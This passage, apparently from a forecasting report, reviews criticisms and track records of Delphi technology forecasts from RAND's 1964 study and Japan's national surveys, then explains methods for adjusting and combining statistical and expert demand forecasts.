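Dropouts made it harder to tell how much people revised their forecasts between rounds. Yokoo and Koshiba compared the first-round answers of people who returned for the second round with those of people who did not. The two groups' medians for technical feasibility differed by more than a year on about half of the topics, while the published medians for the two rounds differed by that much on only 28%. Many of the differences between the groups could be due to chance, since each group had only about 30 people per topic and only around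 a tenth of the differences were statistically significant. But the people who returned had tended to give later dates in the first round. With dropouts included, the median for technical feasibility moved later between rounds on 22% of topics, compared with 16% among the people who answered both times.

The survey's organizers based their main analysis on the first round because they did not want consensus to hide unusual opinions. For example, Yokoo and Koshiba report that a few months before physicists discovered high-temperature superconductors in 1986, some comments in a Japanese survey suggested that an early breakthrough was possible, but the combined forecast did not reflect them.

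None of this measures accuracy. Yokoo and Koshiba describe the first-round answers as slightly optimistic, but in 2016 most of the forecast dates were still in the future, so those forecasts could not yet be checked against outcomes.

### Sackman's critique

The most sweeping criticism of Delphi came from RAND itself. *Delphi Assessment* (Sackman, 1974) reviewed about 150 studies and recommended that institutions stop using conventional Delphi until experiments had established a scientific basis for it. The book *Delphi Critique* (1975) made much the same argument.

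Sackman mainly argued that Delphi creates artificial agreement, because panelists who see the median treat it as the correct answer. He compared the process to a 1936 experiment by the psychologist Muzafer Sherif, which relied on the fact that a fixed point of light appears to move in a completely dark room. Sherif asked people how far the light had moved, and when they heard one another's answers, their estimates soon converged, even though the light had not moved.

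Sackman also cited a 1938 study by McGregor, in which 246 people forecast the next year's membership of the American Communist Party. When they had no data, the middle half of their answers ran from 100,000 to 1,000,000. McGregor then gave them past membership figures that were five times too high, and that range shrank to between 160,000 and 180,000. A separate group with the correct figures gave answers mostly between 33,000 and 38,000, so the first group had converged closely on a number about five times too large.

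The findings on who changes their mind count partly against the charge that panelists merely conform. If everyone just drifted toward the median, the better panelists would move too, but in the 1996 experiment they moved least. Panelists such as a battery chemist and a factory manager can also learn from one another, which Sherif's subjects could not. Both arguments are strongest when the feedback includes reasons. The charge still has force when panelists see only statistics, as in many Delphi studies, and Bolger and Wright accept that pressures toward consensus remain in Delphi.

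Sackman also doubted that experts were necessary. He asked graduate students to rank the developments in Gordon and Helmer's 1964 study by when they expected them to occur, and their rankings typically correlated at about 0.70 with the experts'. In a Canadian study of home communication services, Bedford (1972) found few differences between the forecasts of 26 experts and 25 housewives. These comparisons measured how similar the groups' answers were, not how accurate they were. Sackman's students also answered about six years after the experts, in an informal classroom exercise. Jolson and Rossow's result is better evidence on whether knowledge matters in Delphi, because they could check the answers. They found that feedback helped their panels only on subjects the panelists knew.

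Sackman's third complaint was that panelists give snap judgments on vague questions. As a panelist in one study, he answered 207 questions in 65 minutes, or about 19 seconds each. He compared the questions to inkblots, because each panelist could imagine a different event. For example, "mass information utilities" could mean printed books, the telephone, television or home computers, so the correct date could differ by centuries depending on the meaning.

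Defenders of Delphi generally blamed poor execution. Rowe and Wright recount criticism that early questionnaires were ambiguous and that researchers analyzed the answers superficially. They also cite Linstone and Turoff's explanation that the method looks so simple that people without the necessary skills try to use it. If so, better-run studies could avoid the problem, but readers still have to check whether a particular study did. The laboratory experiments can't settle this because they used almanac questions, which have precise answers by design.

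Sackman also attacked the experiments that Delphi's supporters cited. Campbell (1966) had found that Delphi panels forecast 16 economic indicators better than meetings did. Sackman considered the test unfair because the meetings had no leader and had to spend a fixed time on each indicator. A later experiment supports this objection. Miner (1979) trained leaders to guide group discussions, and their groups did better than Delphi on a measure that combined the quality of a decision with its acceptance by the group.

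Sackman proposed that social scientists design more rigorous questionnaires instead. That would improve the wording and the sampling, but the answers would still be opinions about the future. His critique gives good reasons to distrust a Delphi forecast, but it does not show that another method would do better, because he did not compare Delphi with other forecasting methods such as trend extrapolation.

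### From students to experts and distant dates

Experiments with students may understate what Delphi can do. Rowe and Wright give the example of asking people for the diameter of Jupiter. Someone with no idea may sensibly move from a first guess toward the average, but that average consists of other people's guesses. Experts have knowledge to exchange and better reasons to keep their answers when others disagree. When students forecast the results of college football games in an experiment by Riggs (1983), Delphi improved their forecasts more for a game they knew more about.

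Delphi could compare better or worse with meetings outside the laboratory. Real meetings have bosses and rivalries that student groups lack, so anonymity may help more there. But colleagues also know whose opinion to trust on which subject, and Delphi's anonymity prevents them from using that knowledge. Rowe and Wright raise this possibility but still recommend Delphi based on the available evidence.

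Distant dates are a harder problem than the choice of panelists. Feedback can spread knowledge on an almanac question, where someone in the group may know or nearly know the answer, but nobody on a panel knows when fusion power will become cheap. The panelists may also have read the same reports and share the same bias, leaving them little to teach one another. Sniezek (1990) gave all members of a group the same information and found no substantial difference in accuracy between Delphi and a statistical group.

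The experiments suggest that a second round should help when panelists know different things, explain their reasons and answer a precise question. A panel on fusion power might meet those conditions if it included plasma physicists, turbine engineers and people who finance power stations. But the experiments give no basis for estimating how much more accurate its final forecast date would be.

Researchers could test directly whether feedback rounds improve accuracy by using old surveys that recorded every round. Yokoo and Koshiba published both rounds' results for the 932 topics in Japan's tenth survey, and many of the forecast dates have now passed. If researchers can establish which developments have happened, and when, they could check whether the second-round medians were closer to the actual dates than the first-round medians.

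## How have Delphi forecasts of technology turned out?

About 70% of the developments in Japan's older national Delphi surveys, the longest series of its kind, eventually happened at least in part. RAND's 1964 panels did well on several technologies that were already taking shape, and badly on fusion power, population and crewed spaceflight. Neither record reliably measures how accurate the panels' dates were, and the 70% figure depends heavily on what the auditors counted as a success.

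### RAND's 1964 forecasts

Gordon and Helmer published most of their medians as bars on a chart, but printed exact dates for a few examples and for developments that might have military uses. The table gives ten of these dates from the science and space panels.

| Development | Median date | Quartile range | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global satellite communications | 1968 | 1967–1970 | Happened in 1969 |
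| Oral contraceptives or other simple, cheap fertility control | 1970 | 1970–1983 | Happened |
| New materials for ultra-light construction | 1971 | 1970–1978 | Happened, date unclear |
| Reliable weather forecasts | 1975 | 1972–1988 | Happened, depending on "reliable" |
| Fusion power | 1986 | 1980–2000 | Did not happen |
| Limited control of regional weather | 1990 | 1987–2000 | Did not happen |
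| General immunization against bacteria and viruses | 1994 | 1983–2000 | Did not happen on most readings |
| Chemical control of some hereditary defects | 2000 | 1990–2010 | Feasible by about 2000 |
| Commercial rocket transport around the globe | 2000 | 1985–never | Did not happen |
| Breeding intelligent animals for simple labor | 2020 | 2020–never | Did not happen |

Gordon later reviewed the study and listed 13 developments as on target, including desalination, organ transplants and X-ray lasers. He also listed five big misses: fusion power, weather control, general immunization, a crewed landing on Mars and world population. He was judging his own work in this review, which he called cursory, and he did not say when the successes had happened.

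Some of the successes were easy. US regulators had approved the contraceptive pill in 1960, so the panel was forecasting only its price and spread. The forecast for hereditary defects was more impressive. In 2000, doctors in Paris reported that they had treated infants with an inherited immune disorder by adding a working gene to their cells. European regulators did not approve a gene therapy until 2012, but the panel had forecast only that the technique would be feasible. The date for X-ray lasers also looks accurate. Gordon and Helmer listed the science panel's items in order of median date, with this one between items dated 1983 and 1986, and American physicists demonstrated an X-ray laser in 1984.

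The misses were large. At the study's typical ratio between 90% and 50% dates, the science panel would have been 90% confident of fusion power by about 2004, weather control by about 2011 and general immunization by 2018. A well-calibrated panel will set its 50% dates too early about half the time, but it should rarely set a 90% date too early. However, these three are a selection of the panel's worst forecasts.

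The space forecasts failed for a different reason, a lack of funding. Gordon and Helmer summarized the panels as expecting a permanent Moon base and crewed flights past Mars and Venus by 1984, and a Mars landing by 2000. The space panel had agreed closely about events in the next 15 years, which Gordon and Helmer attributed to the firm timetable that space specialists expected to keep. The last Apollo crew left the Moon in 1972, and no government paid for the Moon base or the planetary missions. The engineers on the panel may have judged the technology well, but their dates also depended on budgets, which they had no special ability to predict.

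The population panel's median forecast for 2000 was 5.1 billion people, but the actual figure was about 6.1 billion. Its median for 2100 was about 8 billion. Bauman (2020) notes in a short RAND article, *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, that the world was already close to that in 2020, with 7.8 billion people, about 80 years early. The panelists disagreed most about how widely people would accept birth control. Gordon and Helmer wondered at the time whether the forecasts would have stayed so optimistic if the panel had spent another round or two examining its reasons. The median curve hardly changed between the first and last questionnaires, so if the panel had a shared bias, the feedback did not correct it.

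Bauman also says that one panelist forecast that people would learn to control gravity. But the science panel's median date for this fell before 2100, so at least half of the respondents thought it would more likely than not happen by then. Gordon and Helmer wrote that they were surprised the panel had not rejected the idea outright.

The panel on war gave a median chance of 10% for another major war within 10 years, and 20% within 25. No such war occurred, so the two forecasts have good Brier scores of 0.01 and 0.04. However, a single outcome is weak evidence of skill.

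### Japan's surveys and their auditors

Japan's national surveys look about 30 years ahead and take place roughly every five years. The National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), a government research institute, took over with the fifth survey, published in 1992. *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) reports that the number of topics rose from 644 in 1971 to 1,149 in 1992. Between 1,316 and 2,482 people answered each of the first five surveys.

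All of these surveys had two rounds. NISTEP's *The 5th Technology Forecast Survey* reports that the organizers sent the first questionnaire to 3,334 people in July 1991, and 2,781 (83%) replied. In December, 86% of those who had replied also answered the second round, compared with 45% in 2014. Company staff and university staff each made up a little over a third of the final panel. The format has changed little since. NISTEP's call for participants in the twelfth survey (2024) describes about 836 topics in eight fields, two rounds, and a horizon of 2055.

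NISTEP's surveys go back far enough for it to check the old forecasts. It first checked the 1971 survey, then added one more old survey to the review each time it ran a new one. For the ninth survey, 12 expert panels classified each topic from the first five surveys as fully realized, partially realized or not realized as of late 2009. The panels settled each case by discussion, according to the Japanese original of Yokoo's article (2010). The realization rate, which counts both full and partial realization, was about 70%.

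The panels often could not determine when a development had happened, so they did not compare the forecast year with the actual one. The 70% realization rate would therefore have been the same if the respondents had given completely different dates. Other specialists had already chosen and worded the topics, and the rate measures how well those specialists picked developments that would eventually happen. Readers can learn almost nothing from it about the answers respondents gave in the two rounds.

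Two of Yokoo's other findings indicate that respondents could at least roughly tell near developments from distant ones. Topics they expected early had higher realization rates than topics they expected late. Of the topics they expected after the 20-year audit, only 20% to 30% had been fully or partly realized by then.

Experts in the 1992 survey often expected life-science advances to come later than they did. They dated 46 life-science topics 2010 or later, but the auditors judged that 29 of these had fully or partially happened by the end of 2009. In energy and space, only one or two topics came early. Yokoo suggests that experts may fall back on a stereotype that medical and biological advances must take a long time.

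A few topics from the 1992 survey have outcomes clear enough to date. The respondents expected an established treatment for AIDS in 2006, but doctors had effective drug combinations by 1996. They expected the sequence of all human DNA in 2010. The Human Genome Project announced its completion in 2003, but it left gaps that researchers filled only in the early 2020s, so the forecast was either seven years too late or more than ten years too early. They also expected scientists to be able to give several days' warning of large earthquakes by 2010, which did not happen. These topics are too few to estimate a typical error, but they show that the errors went in both directions.

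### Full and partial realization

The Institute for Future Engineering, which has helped to run the surveys, compared them in *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey*. The study assessed each survey about 20 years after it was conducted.

| Survey | Year of audit | Fully realized | Partially realized | Not realized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
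| 1982 | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 1987 | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 1992 | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

Of the forecasts in the 1992 survey, 10% were fully realized and 68% were realized at least in part. Counting each partial realization as half gives a score of 39%. The usual headline figure of about 70% therefore consists mostly of forecasts that were only partly realized.

The share of topics that were fully realized fell with every survey, but the panels did not necessarily get worse. In the 1971 survey, 24% of the topics were forecast for the near term, compared with under 2% in 1992, so the later topics had less extra time to be realized. Topics about whether a technology would come into widespread use also rose from 19% to 27% of the total. Auditors often class these as partially realized because it is hard to say how much use counts as widespread.

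The auditors could be very generous with partial credit. Yokoo lists 13 topics from the 1992 survey as examples of developments that arrived more than five years early, but the auditors had judged all 13 only partially realized. One was that human efforts, such as cleaner energy, would help balance the Earth's heat budget. Another was that scientists would work out how individuals age and use this knowledge in anti-aging therapy. By 2009 there had been some progress on both, but few people would have said that either forecast had come true.

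Judgments of the same survey also varied. For the 1977 survey, the figures in the table add up to 84% at the 1994 audit, but Cuhls (2016), in *Shaping the Future*, gives 68%, along with 69%, 73% and 66% for the 1971, 1982 and 1987 surveys. A technology that exists in 1994 usually still exists later, so the 16-point fall probably reflects different judges, standards or topic selection.

In the first audit, NISTEP's auditors checked 530 of the 644 topics from 1971. According to NISTEP, they chose the topics with forecast dates before 1991 and added later ones that had already been realized. If they left out later topics that had not been realized, the 64% figure was too high as an estimate for the whole survey, though it would be unfair to count a topic as a failure before its forecast date.

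In the latest audit, *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2022), the Institute for Future Engineering checked 1,596 topics. Of these, 1,065 came from the 2001 survey, 384 appeared only in the 1997 survey, and 147 came from the 1992 survey and had been judged unrealized in earlier audits. The institute's staff first looked for evidence in press releases and news reports. For topics they could not settle objectively, they sent an online questionnaire to NISTEP's network of experts. Specialists with experience of the surveys made the final judgments. The realization rate, including partial realization, was again about 70%.

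These auditors at least looked for documents before asking for opinions. But their rules let them class a topic as partially realized if its definition was unclear and it had come about to some degree, so vague wording raises the score.

### Which topics failed, and why

The 2009 audit found high realization rates in the environment, safety, health care and the life sciences. Information and communications had the highest rate when only fully realized topics were counted. Energy and transport had the lowest rates. Topics that respondents had rated unimportant also tended not to be realized, although some in information technology were.

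Yokoo reports that technical difficulty was the most common reason that forecast technologies were not realized. It accounted for more than three-quarters of the unrealized topics in medicine and health. An HIV vaccine, for example, was forecast for 2003. In energy, transport, construction, space and ocean technology, cost was often as large an obstacle as technical difficulty, and sometimes the largest. Social obstacles stopped some technologies that engineers might have delivered, such as the disposal of high-level nuclear waste, which was forecast for 2009.

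About 30% of the unrealized communications topics in the 1987 and 1992 surveys failed because something better came along. Respondents in 1992 expected ISDN, an international network of digital telephone lines, to reach almost every country by 2004. Respondents in 1987 expected people to subscribe to electronic newspapers that arrived as scrambled broadcasts, and the auditors attributed that failure to low demand. In both cases the panel correctly foresaw what people would want to do, but the topic specified the wrong technology. An audit has to count these topics as failures, but a planner in 1987 who concluded that people would read the news on screens would have been right.

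### Cloning and cancer

In the 1971 survey, respondents predicted that laboratory animals would be copied from ordinary body cells in 2000. Scientists in Scotland announced Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult sheep's cell, in February 1997. By that measure, the prediction made 26 years earlier was off by only about three years.

However, NISTEP had asked a similar question just before the announcement, and its 1997 panel gave 2015 as the date for cloning livestock from body cells. Yokoo concludes in the Japanese article that the 1971 date should be read loosely, as a sign that about half the experts thought cloning was possible in the long run. The 1971 forecast looks very accurate only because people assume that later experts, who knew far more, came at least as close to the truth.

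Yokoo blames the median for the 1997 error because it can hide a far-sighted minority, as the combined forecast did with high-temperature superconductors. Suppose 20 of 100 respondents had answered 1998, and the other 80 had spread their answers evenly between 2010 and 2025. The median would be about 2016, which would not show that a fifth of the panel expected a breakthrough almost at once. A quartile range would also hide them, because it leaves out the earliest quarter of the answers, but a chart of all the answers would show them.

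The 18-year gap between 1997 and 2015 also overstates the mistake. The Japanese survey covered the practical use of livestock cloning, while Dolly was a single laboratory success, and cloned herds were not yet available to farmers in 1997. The panel still failed to anticipate the breakthrough, but part of the gap comes from comparing a forecast of practical use with the date of a laboratory result.

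The forecasts about cancer metastasis, the spread of a tumor to other parts of the body, were wrong in a different way. Respondents in four successive surveys predicted when there would be effective ways to prevent it. The later surveys have two dates because the topic appeared under both medicine and the life sciences.

| Survey | Forecast date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1993 | 16 |
| 1982 | 1999 and 2003 | 17 and 21 |
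| 1987 | 2002 and 2005 | 15 and 18 |
| 1992 | 2007 and 2011 | 15 and 19 |

Over the 15 years from 1977 to 1992, the earlier of the two dates slipped by 14 years. In the ninth survey, respondents expected a suitable drug by 2023 and general clinical use by 2032. Each panel seems to have given much the same answer, that the problem was important and would take another 15 to 20 years. The forecast date for city traffic control also slipped, from 1983 to 1996, 1997, 1998 and then 2003.

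A forecast date that recedes by about a year for every year that passes contains very little information about when the event will happen. A reader with only the 1977 survey would see nothing unusual in its date and might plan around it. The pattern appears only when someone asks the same question repeatedly, which is a good argument for a long series of surveys.

Receding dates are also a sign of optimism, and a smaller re-examination found optimism too. Kreling (1977), in *Should we trust the oracle?*, asked contributors to a 1969 Delphi study to review their predictions. The forecasts had been too optimistic, and many of the contributors had become thoroughly disillusioned with the project. Kreling concluded that the original study's value was in considerable doubt. This was one study covering less than a decade, and contributors who disliked the process may have judged its results harshly,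 but they had no obvious reason to exaggerate their own errors.

### Why the records are hard to score

Luke Muehlhauser wrote *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) for Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that also commissioned Mullins's study. He searched for evidence on forecasts of ten years or more and concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from past exercises. Several of his examples come from RAND's 1964 study.

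The forecast of general immunization is hard to score because it could mean a universal vaccine, a single vaccine against several diseases, or the wide delivery of vaccines against several common ones. Gordon counted it as a big miss, but it arguably came true if it meant wide delivery. The panel also predicted reliable weather forecasts without saying how accurate they had to be. By contrast, a 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000 is easy to score, and it was about 4% too high.

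More exact wording can cause a forecast to be scored as a failure over a detail that hardly matters to its users. The 1987 and 1992 Japanese surveys asked about large solar cells that were more than 20% efficient and made of amorphous silicon, a form without a regular crystal structure. The auditors judged this unrealized, although solar power spread around the world, mostly using crystalline silicon. For the ninth survey, the organizers dropped the material from the question and asked about cheap, large thin-film cells of at least 20% efficiency.

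Even a precise forecast can be hard to check when the data are incomplete. Muehlhauser describes a 1980 forecast that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000. The researchers checking it found two sources, but neither had a figure for 2000, so they had to estimate one.

Muehlhauser's most serious objection to figures like Japan's 70% is that they have no baseline. A forecaster can achieve a high success rate by choosing easy questions. Someone who answered "yes, eventually" to every topic in the Japanese surveys would have matched the realization rate exactly, without knowing any science. To test whether the experts added anything, the organizers could have asked educated people outside the field about the same topics, or extended past trends where data existed. If the outsiders had been as good as the experts at identifying the topics that later failed, the 70% would be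 no evidence of expertise.

He also points out that people running long-range exercises seldom planned to check the results, so forecasters had little reason to try hard to be accurate. Japan is a partial exception, since NISTEP has repeatedly checked its past surveys. But the outcomes would not be known for decades, by which time many respondents would have retired, and the realization rate did not take into account the dates they had forecast.

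Cuhls, who has worked on German surveys run jointly with Japan's, rejects the practice of counting how many forecasts come true. In her view, the purpose of a survey is to help people shape the future, and a government that acts on one changes the outcome. She cites the fax machine. In 1972, Japanese ministries encouraged companies to back it because of the Delphi results. An auditor would count its success as a correct forecast, even though the survey may have helped to cause it. Conversely, if officials read a forecast, decide that the technology is undesirable and stop funding it, the survey has been useful but the forecast is counted as a failure.

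This probably did not happen often enough to explain the overall rate. Cuhls writes that the early surveys had no explicit role in public policy and only a moderate link to the government's research plans. According to an evaluation of the later surveys, policymakers did not know about them. Many of the topics, such as sequencing human DNA, also depended on scientists in other countries, who had little reason to follow a Japanese survey.

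## How do experts adjust a statistical forecast?

Expert adjustment always has a baseline against which the experts can be judged, which Japan's surveys lacked. Companies mostly let their planners change the baseline freely. The main alternative is mechanical combination, in which the expert makes a separate forecast and a formula averages it with the model's. The formula limits the harm from a bad judgment, but it is much harder to apply once the expert has seen the baseline.

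### From the baseline to the score

In *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues followed how forecasts were adjusted at a drug maker, a food maker, a household products maker and a retailer. Software produced a baseline forecast by fitting a simple model to past sales. Staff from forecasting, marketing, production and sales then compared the baseline with what they knew about promotions, customers and the weather, and agreed on a final number.

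These companies took too little care with the first step, the statistical forecast. At two of them, repeating the last period's sales compared well with the model's forecasts. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, found that forecasters sometimes fitted models to only six months of data. An expert who adjusts such a forecast is partly making up for a weak model, and improving the model might take less effort.

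The expert's job is to identify relevant information missing from the model. Armstrong and Collopy (1998), in *Integration of Statistical Methods and Judgment for Time Series Forecasting*, list recent shocks, past events that will not recur, and expected events with no precedent. An expert should not raise the forecast for a shop's regular December sale if the model already includes a December peak, because that would count the sale twice.

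After estimating the effect and changing the forecast, the expert should record the reason. Armstrong and Collopy also want a record of what changed, when, and who changed it. Three of the four companies had software with space for notes, but their forecasters could not use the notes to explain past adjustments.

Once the outcome is known, the company can score both versions:

forecast value added = |baseline − outcome| − |adjusted forecast − outcome|

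In an example from Fildes and Goodwin, a planner raises a baseline forecast of 600 units to 650, and sales turn out to be 580. The adjustment increases the error from 20 units to 70, so forecast value added is −50. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, describe this kind of analysis as common practice. The analysis needs many forecasts, since one good or bad result may be luck. For the same reason, the *Forecasting* review advises against giving planners feedback on only the latest outcome, and suggests showing them their bias over several recent periods.

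An unadjusted model forecast can also be too easy a baseline for experts to beat. Armstrong and Collopy describe a simple rule that adds half of the model's latest error to its next forecast. If the model forecast 100 and the outcome was 106, the rule raises the next forecast by 3. In some studies of economic models, such rules improved accuracy about as much as experts did, although McNees (1996) found the experts more accurate. Comparing experts with this rule as well would show whether they improve accuracy more than a correction that needs no expertise.

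### What the expert can change

The simplest adjustment is to add an amount to the statistical forecast. If a hospital places a one-off order for 500 units, a planner raises a forecast of 2,000 to 2,500. Multiplying by a factor is better when the effect grows with normal sales. For a promotion that usually raises sales by 20%, the planner multiplies by 1.2, which turns 2,000 into 2,400 and 200 into 240.

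For long-range forecasts, the expert may change the growth rate. A component that costs $100 and gets 10% cheaper every year will cost about $35 after ten years. If the expert thinks a shortage of materials will slow the fall to 7% a year, the forecast becomes about $48. The adjustment adds only $3 to the forecast for the first year, but the difference grows over the ten years because the rate compounds.

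Armstrong and Collopy illustrate their method with a bet that Julian Simon made with the ecologist Paul Ehrlich in 1980. Simon bet that the real prices of five metals would not rise over ten years, and he won on all five. A standard model extended the recent trend and forecast a sharp rise in the price of chromium. Armstrong and Collopy instead specified that long-run forces, such as better mining and recycling, pushed prices down, and their method forecast a short rise followed by a decline. They knew the result of the bet when they published the example, so it does not test the method.

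An expert may also know that the future has become less certain without knowing whether the outcome will be higher or lower than forecast. If a court is about to decide whether a product can stay on the market, the expert might keep the central forecast at 2,000 and widen the range from 1,800–2,200 to 1,500–2,500. In 1998 Armstrong and Collopy found little research on using judgment to set ranges.

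Quantities that grow by a percentage are best adjusted on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal ratios. Suppose installed capacity is 100 units and doubles every two years, so the baseline is 200 in two years and 3,200 in ten. An expert expects a two-year pause, which costs one doubling. Halving both forecasts gives 100 and 1,600. Subtracting 1,600 units from both would make the earlier one negative. In symbols, multiplying a baseline *B* by a factor *k* becomes an addition:

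log(*kB*) = log *B* + log *k*

Steady growth is a straight line on this scale, and changing the growth rate changes its slope.

Ranges and averages also work better on a logarithmic scale. If forecasts are often wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the range around a forecast of 1,600 should run from 800 to 3,200, although it looks lopsided in ordinary units. The logarithmic average of forecasts of 400 and 1,600 is 800, while the ordinary average is 1,000. However, converting a central forecast back from logarithms usually gives a median, so a planner who needs the mean, for example to budget for many projects, must use a higher figure. Adjustments for a fixed addition, such as one new factory, should still be made on the ordinary scale.

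### Weighting the model and the expert

Goodwin (2002), in *Integrating management judgment and statistical methods to improve short-term forecasts*, distinguishes voluntary integration, where the expert decides how much to use the model, from mechanical integration, where a formula determines this. The standard formula comes from Bates and Granger (1969). In their procedure, as described in *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026), the forecaster first corrects each forecast for its average bias and then gives more weight to the one with smaller errors.

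Let *b* be the model's forecast, *x* the expert's, and *w* the weight on the model. The combined forecast is

*c* = *wb* + (1 − *w*)*x*

If neither forecast is biased, the combined forecast is not biased either. If their errors are also independent, with standard deviations *s_b* and *s_x*, the variance of the combined error is

*V* = *w*²*s_b*² + (1 − *w*)²*s_x*²

To find the smallest variance, set the derivative with respect to *w* to zero:

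2*w s_b*² − 2(1 − *w*)*s_x*² = 0

*w* = *s_x*² / (*s_b*² + *s_x*²)

Each forecast's weight is therefore proportional to one divided by its error variance.

Suppose the model's baseline forecast is 100 with a standard deviation of 4, and the expert independently forecasts 120 with a standard deviation of 8. The weight on the model is 64/80, or 0.8, so the combined forecast is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 120 = 104. Its standard deviation is about 3.6, slightly lower than the model's. If the outcome is 110, the baseline is off by 10 and the combined forecast by 6, so forecast value added is 4. Replacing the baseline with the expert's 120 would have added no value, because 120 is also off by 10.

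The 20-point gap between the forecasts should worry the planner, though. If both standard deviations are right and neither forecast is biased, a gap that large would occur only about one time in 40. Perhaps the expert knows about an event that will make the model's error much larger than usual. The standard deviations come from past errors, mostly in ordinary periods, so the formula may give the expert too little weight when expert knowledge is most useful.

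### Half model, half manager

In *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, Blattberg and Hoch (1990) proposed a simpler rule that gives the model and the manager 50% weight each. In all five business forecasting situations they studied, a combination did better than the model or the managers alone. On average it raised R², the share of variation in the outcomes that the forecasts explained, by 0.09 over the better of the two. Armstrong and Collopy point out that the study did not estimate how much the errors shrank.

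In the example above, equal weighting would be a mistake because it gives a forecast of 110 with a standard deviation of about 4.5, compared with 4 for the model alone. When errors are independent and unbiased, a simple average beats the better forecast only if the worse one's error variance is less than three times as large, and here it is four times as large. An outcome of 110 would still make the average look perfect, so a single result is a poor basis for choosing weights.

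Yet Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) report in *Forecast combinations* that simple averages are consistently hard to beat. In *The forecast combination puzzle*, Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues attribute this to companies having to estimate the best weights from limited data. If errors in the estimated weight *w* are independent of the forecasts, they increase the combined variance by the variance of *w* times the variance of the gap between the forecasts. In the example, the gap has a variance of 80, so a standard deviation of 0.2 in *w* would add 0.04 × 80 = 3.2 to the combined variance of 12.8, bringing it to 16, the same as the model's alone.

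Giving the model and the expert equal weight is a sensible default when they have short records or similar accuracy. Armstrong and Collopy recommend equal weights as a benchmark. They would give experts more weight after a disruption whose cause the experts know, and models more weight as the data improve. They also want forecasters to set any unequal weights in advance, without relying on the opinion of the experts involved.

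### When the expert has seen the baseline

An expert who has seen the baseline tends to anchor on it, adjusting too little from that starting number. Suppose an expert would have said 120 but says 108 after seeing a baseline of 100. That estimate already gives the model a weight of 60%. Putting 108 into the earlier formula with its original weights gives 101.6 and raises the model's total weight to 92%.

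The errors are now correlated as well, because part of the model's error is in the expert's number. If *r* is the correlation, the best weight on the model becomes

*w* = (*s_x*² − *r s_b s_x*) / (*s_b*² + *s_x*² − 2*r s_b s_x*)

The table applies this to the original forecasts of 100 and 120, keeping the standard deviations at 4 and 8.

| Correlation of errors | Weight on expert | Combined forecast |
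|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 104 |
| 0.25 | 12.5% | 102.5 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 100 |
| 0.7 | −18% | 96.4 |

Claeskens and colleagues show that one of the weights turns negative when the correlation exceeds the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger, here 0.5. A negative weight can make sense when the two forecasts tend to err together and the expert errs by more, because an unusually high number from the expert is then a sign that both are too high. But few companies could estimate the correlation well enough to act on this.

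With enough records, the formula can correct for consistent anchoring. For the expert who says 108, the revised forecast has a standard deviation of 4, and its errors have a correlation of 0.6 with the model's. Because the model's standard deviation is also 4, each forecast gets half the weight, and the result is again 104. The correction fails if the expert anchors strongly in some months and weakly in others.

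Blattberg and Hoch's rule of averaging the statistical and expert forecasts has a different effect when the expert forecast is an adjustment of the statistical one. Averaging a baseline of 100 with an adjusted forecast of 120 gives 110, which halves the adjustment. Fildes and colleagues note that this helps if planners overreact, but makes the forecast worse if they are anchored and have already adjusted the baseline too little.

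The opposite problem occurs when people make their own forecast first. Armstrong and Collopy describe an experiment by Lim and O'Connor (1995) in which participants then saw a statistical forecast and gave it too little weight, even when they received information on its reliability. It is safer to collect the expert's forecast before showing the baseline, then combine the two with a formula. In *The Accuracy of Combining Judgemental and Statistical Forecasts*, a laboratory study of 68 monthly series, plain averaging of judgmental forecasts worked far better than combining them by judgment. Even when the baseline is hidden, the expert's forecast may not be independent of it, because the expert may have studied the same sales history. Armstrong (2001) writes in *Combining Forecasts* that forecast errors are almost always positively correlated, and recommends using different data and methods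 to reduce the overlap.

### Rules that discipline adjustment

Where planners adjust forecasts freely, requiring a reason takes little effort and has some experimental support. Goodwin (2000), in *Improving the voluntary integration of statistical forecasts and judgment*, tested three procedures. Accuracy improved when the statistical forecast stood unless participants explicitly asked to change it, and when they had to record a reason for a change. Asking for the size of the adjustment instead of a revised forecast was less successful. Fildes and colleagues suggest having planners choose reasons from a standard list, which would also let a company check which kinds of reason tend to produce good adjustments.

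Planners can also estimate each cause separately. If they expect a promotion to raise sales by 15%, a rival's shortage to raise them by 5%, and a price rise to cut them by 8%, they multiply the forecast by 1.15 × 1.05 × 0.92, or about 1.11. *Forecasting* cites an experiment by Webby and colleagues (2005) in which breaking the task up improved accuracy. Marmier and Cheikhrouhou (2010) built a procedure around the effects of separate events. According to *Hierarchical Neural Additive Models for Interpretable Demand Forecasts* (2024), the procedure beat both unaided adjustments and purely statistical forecasts in two case studies.

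Multiplying the effects assumes that they do not overlap. If the promotion mainly attracts customers who could not buy from the rival, the planner has counted them twice. *JudgeCast* (2026) describes an automated system that rates each factor's effect on a five-step scale from strongly negative to strongly positive. The system then sets one adjustment for the whole combination, based on earlier periods with the same ratings. Double counting can also happen between departments. Önkal, Gönül and Lawrence warn that several people may adjust the same forecast for the same reason. If sales and marketing each add 10% for the same promotion, the forecast rises by 21%.

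With structured analogies, experts base the size of an adjustment on past cases. According to *Forecasting*, they list similar cases with their outcomes and rate how similar each one is, and a facilitator averages the outcomes, weighted by those ratings. If three past promotions raised sales by 30%, 20% and 10%, and have similarity ratings of 5, 3 and 2, the estimated increase is 23%. Lee and colleagues (2007) found that giving people a database of comparable past cases improved their adjustments. Experts who rely on memory may recall mostly successes, so a complete database is safer.

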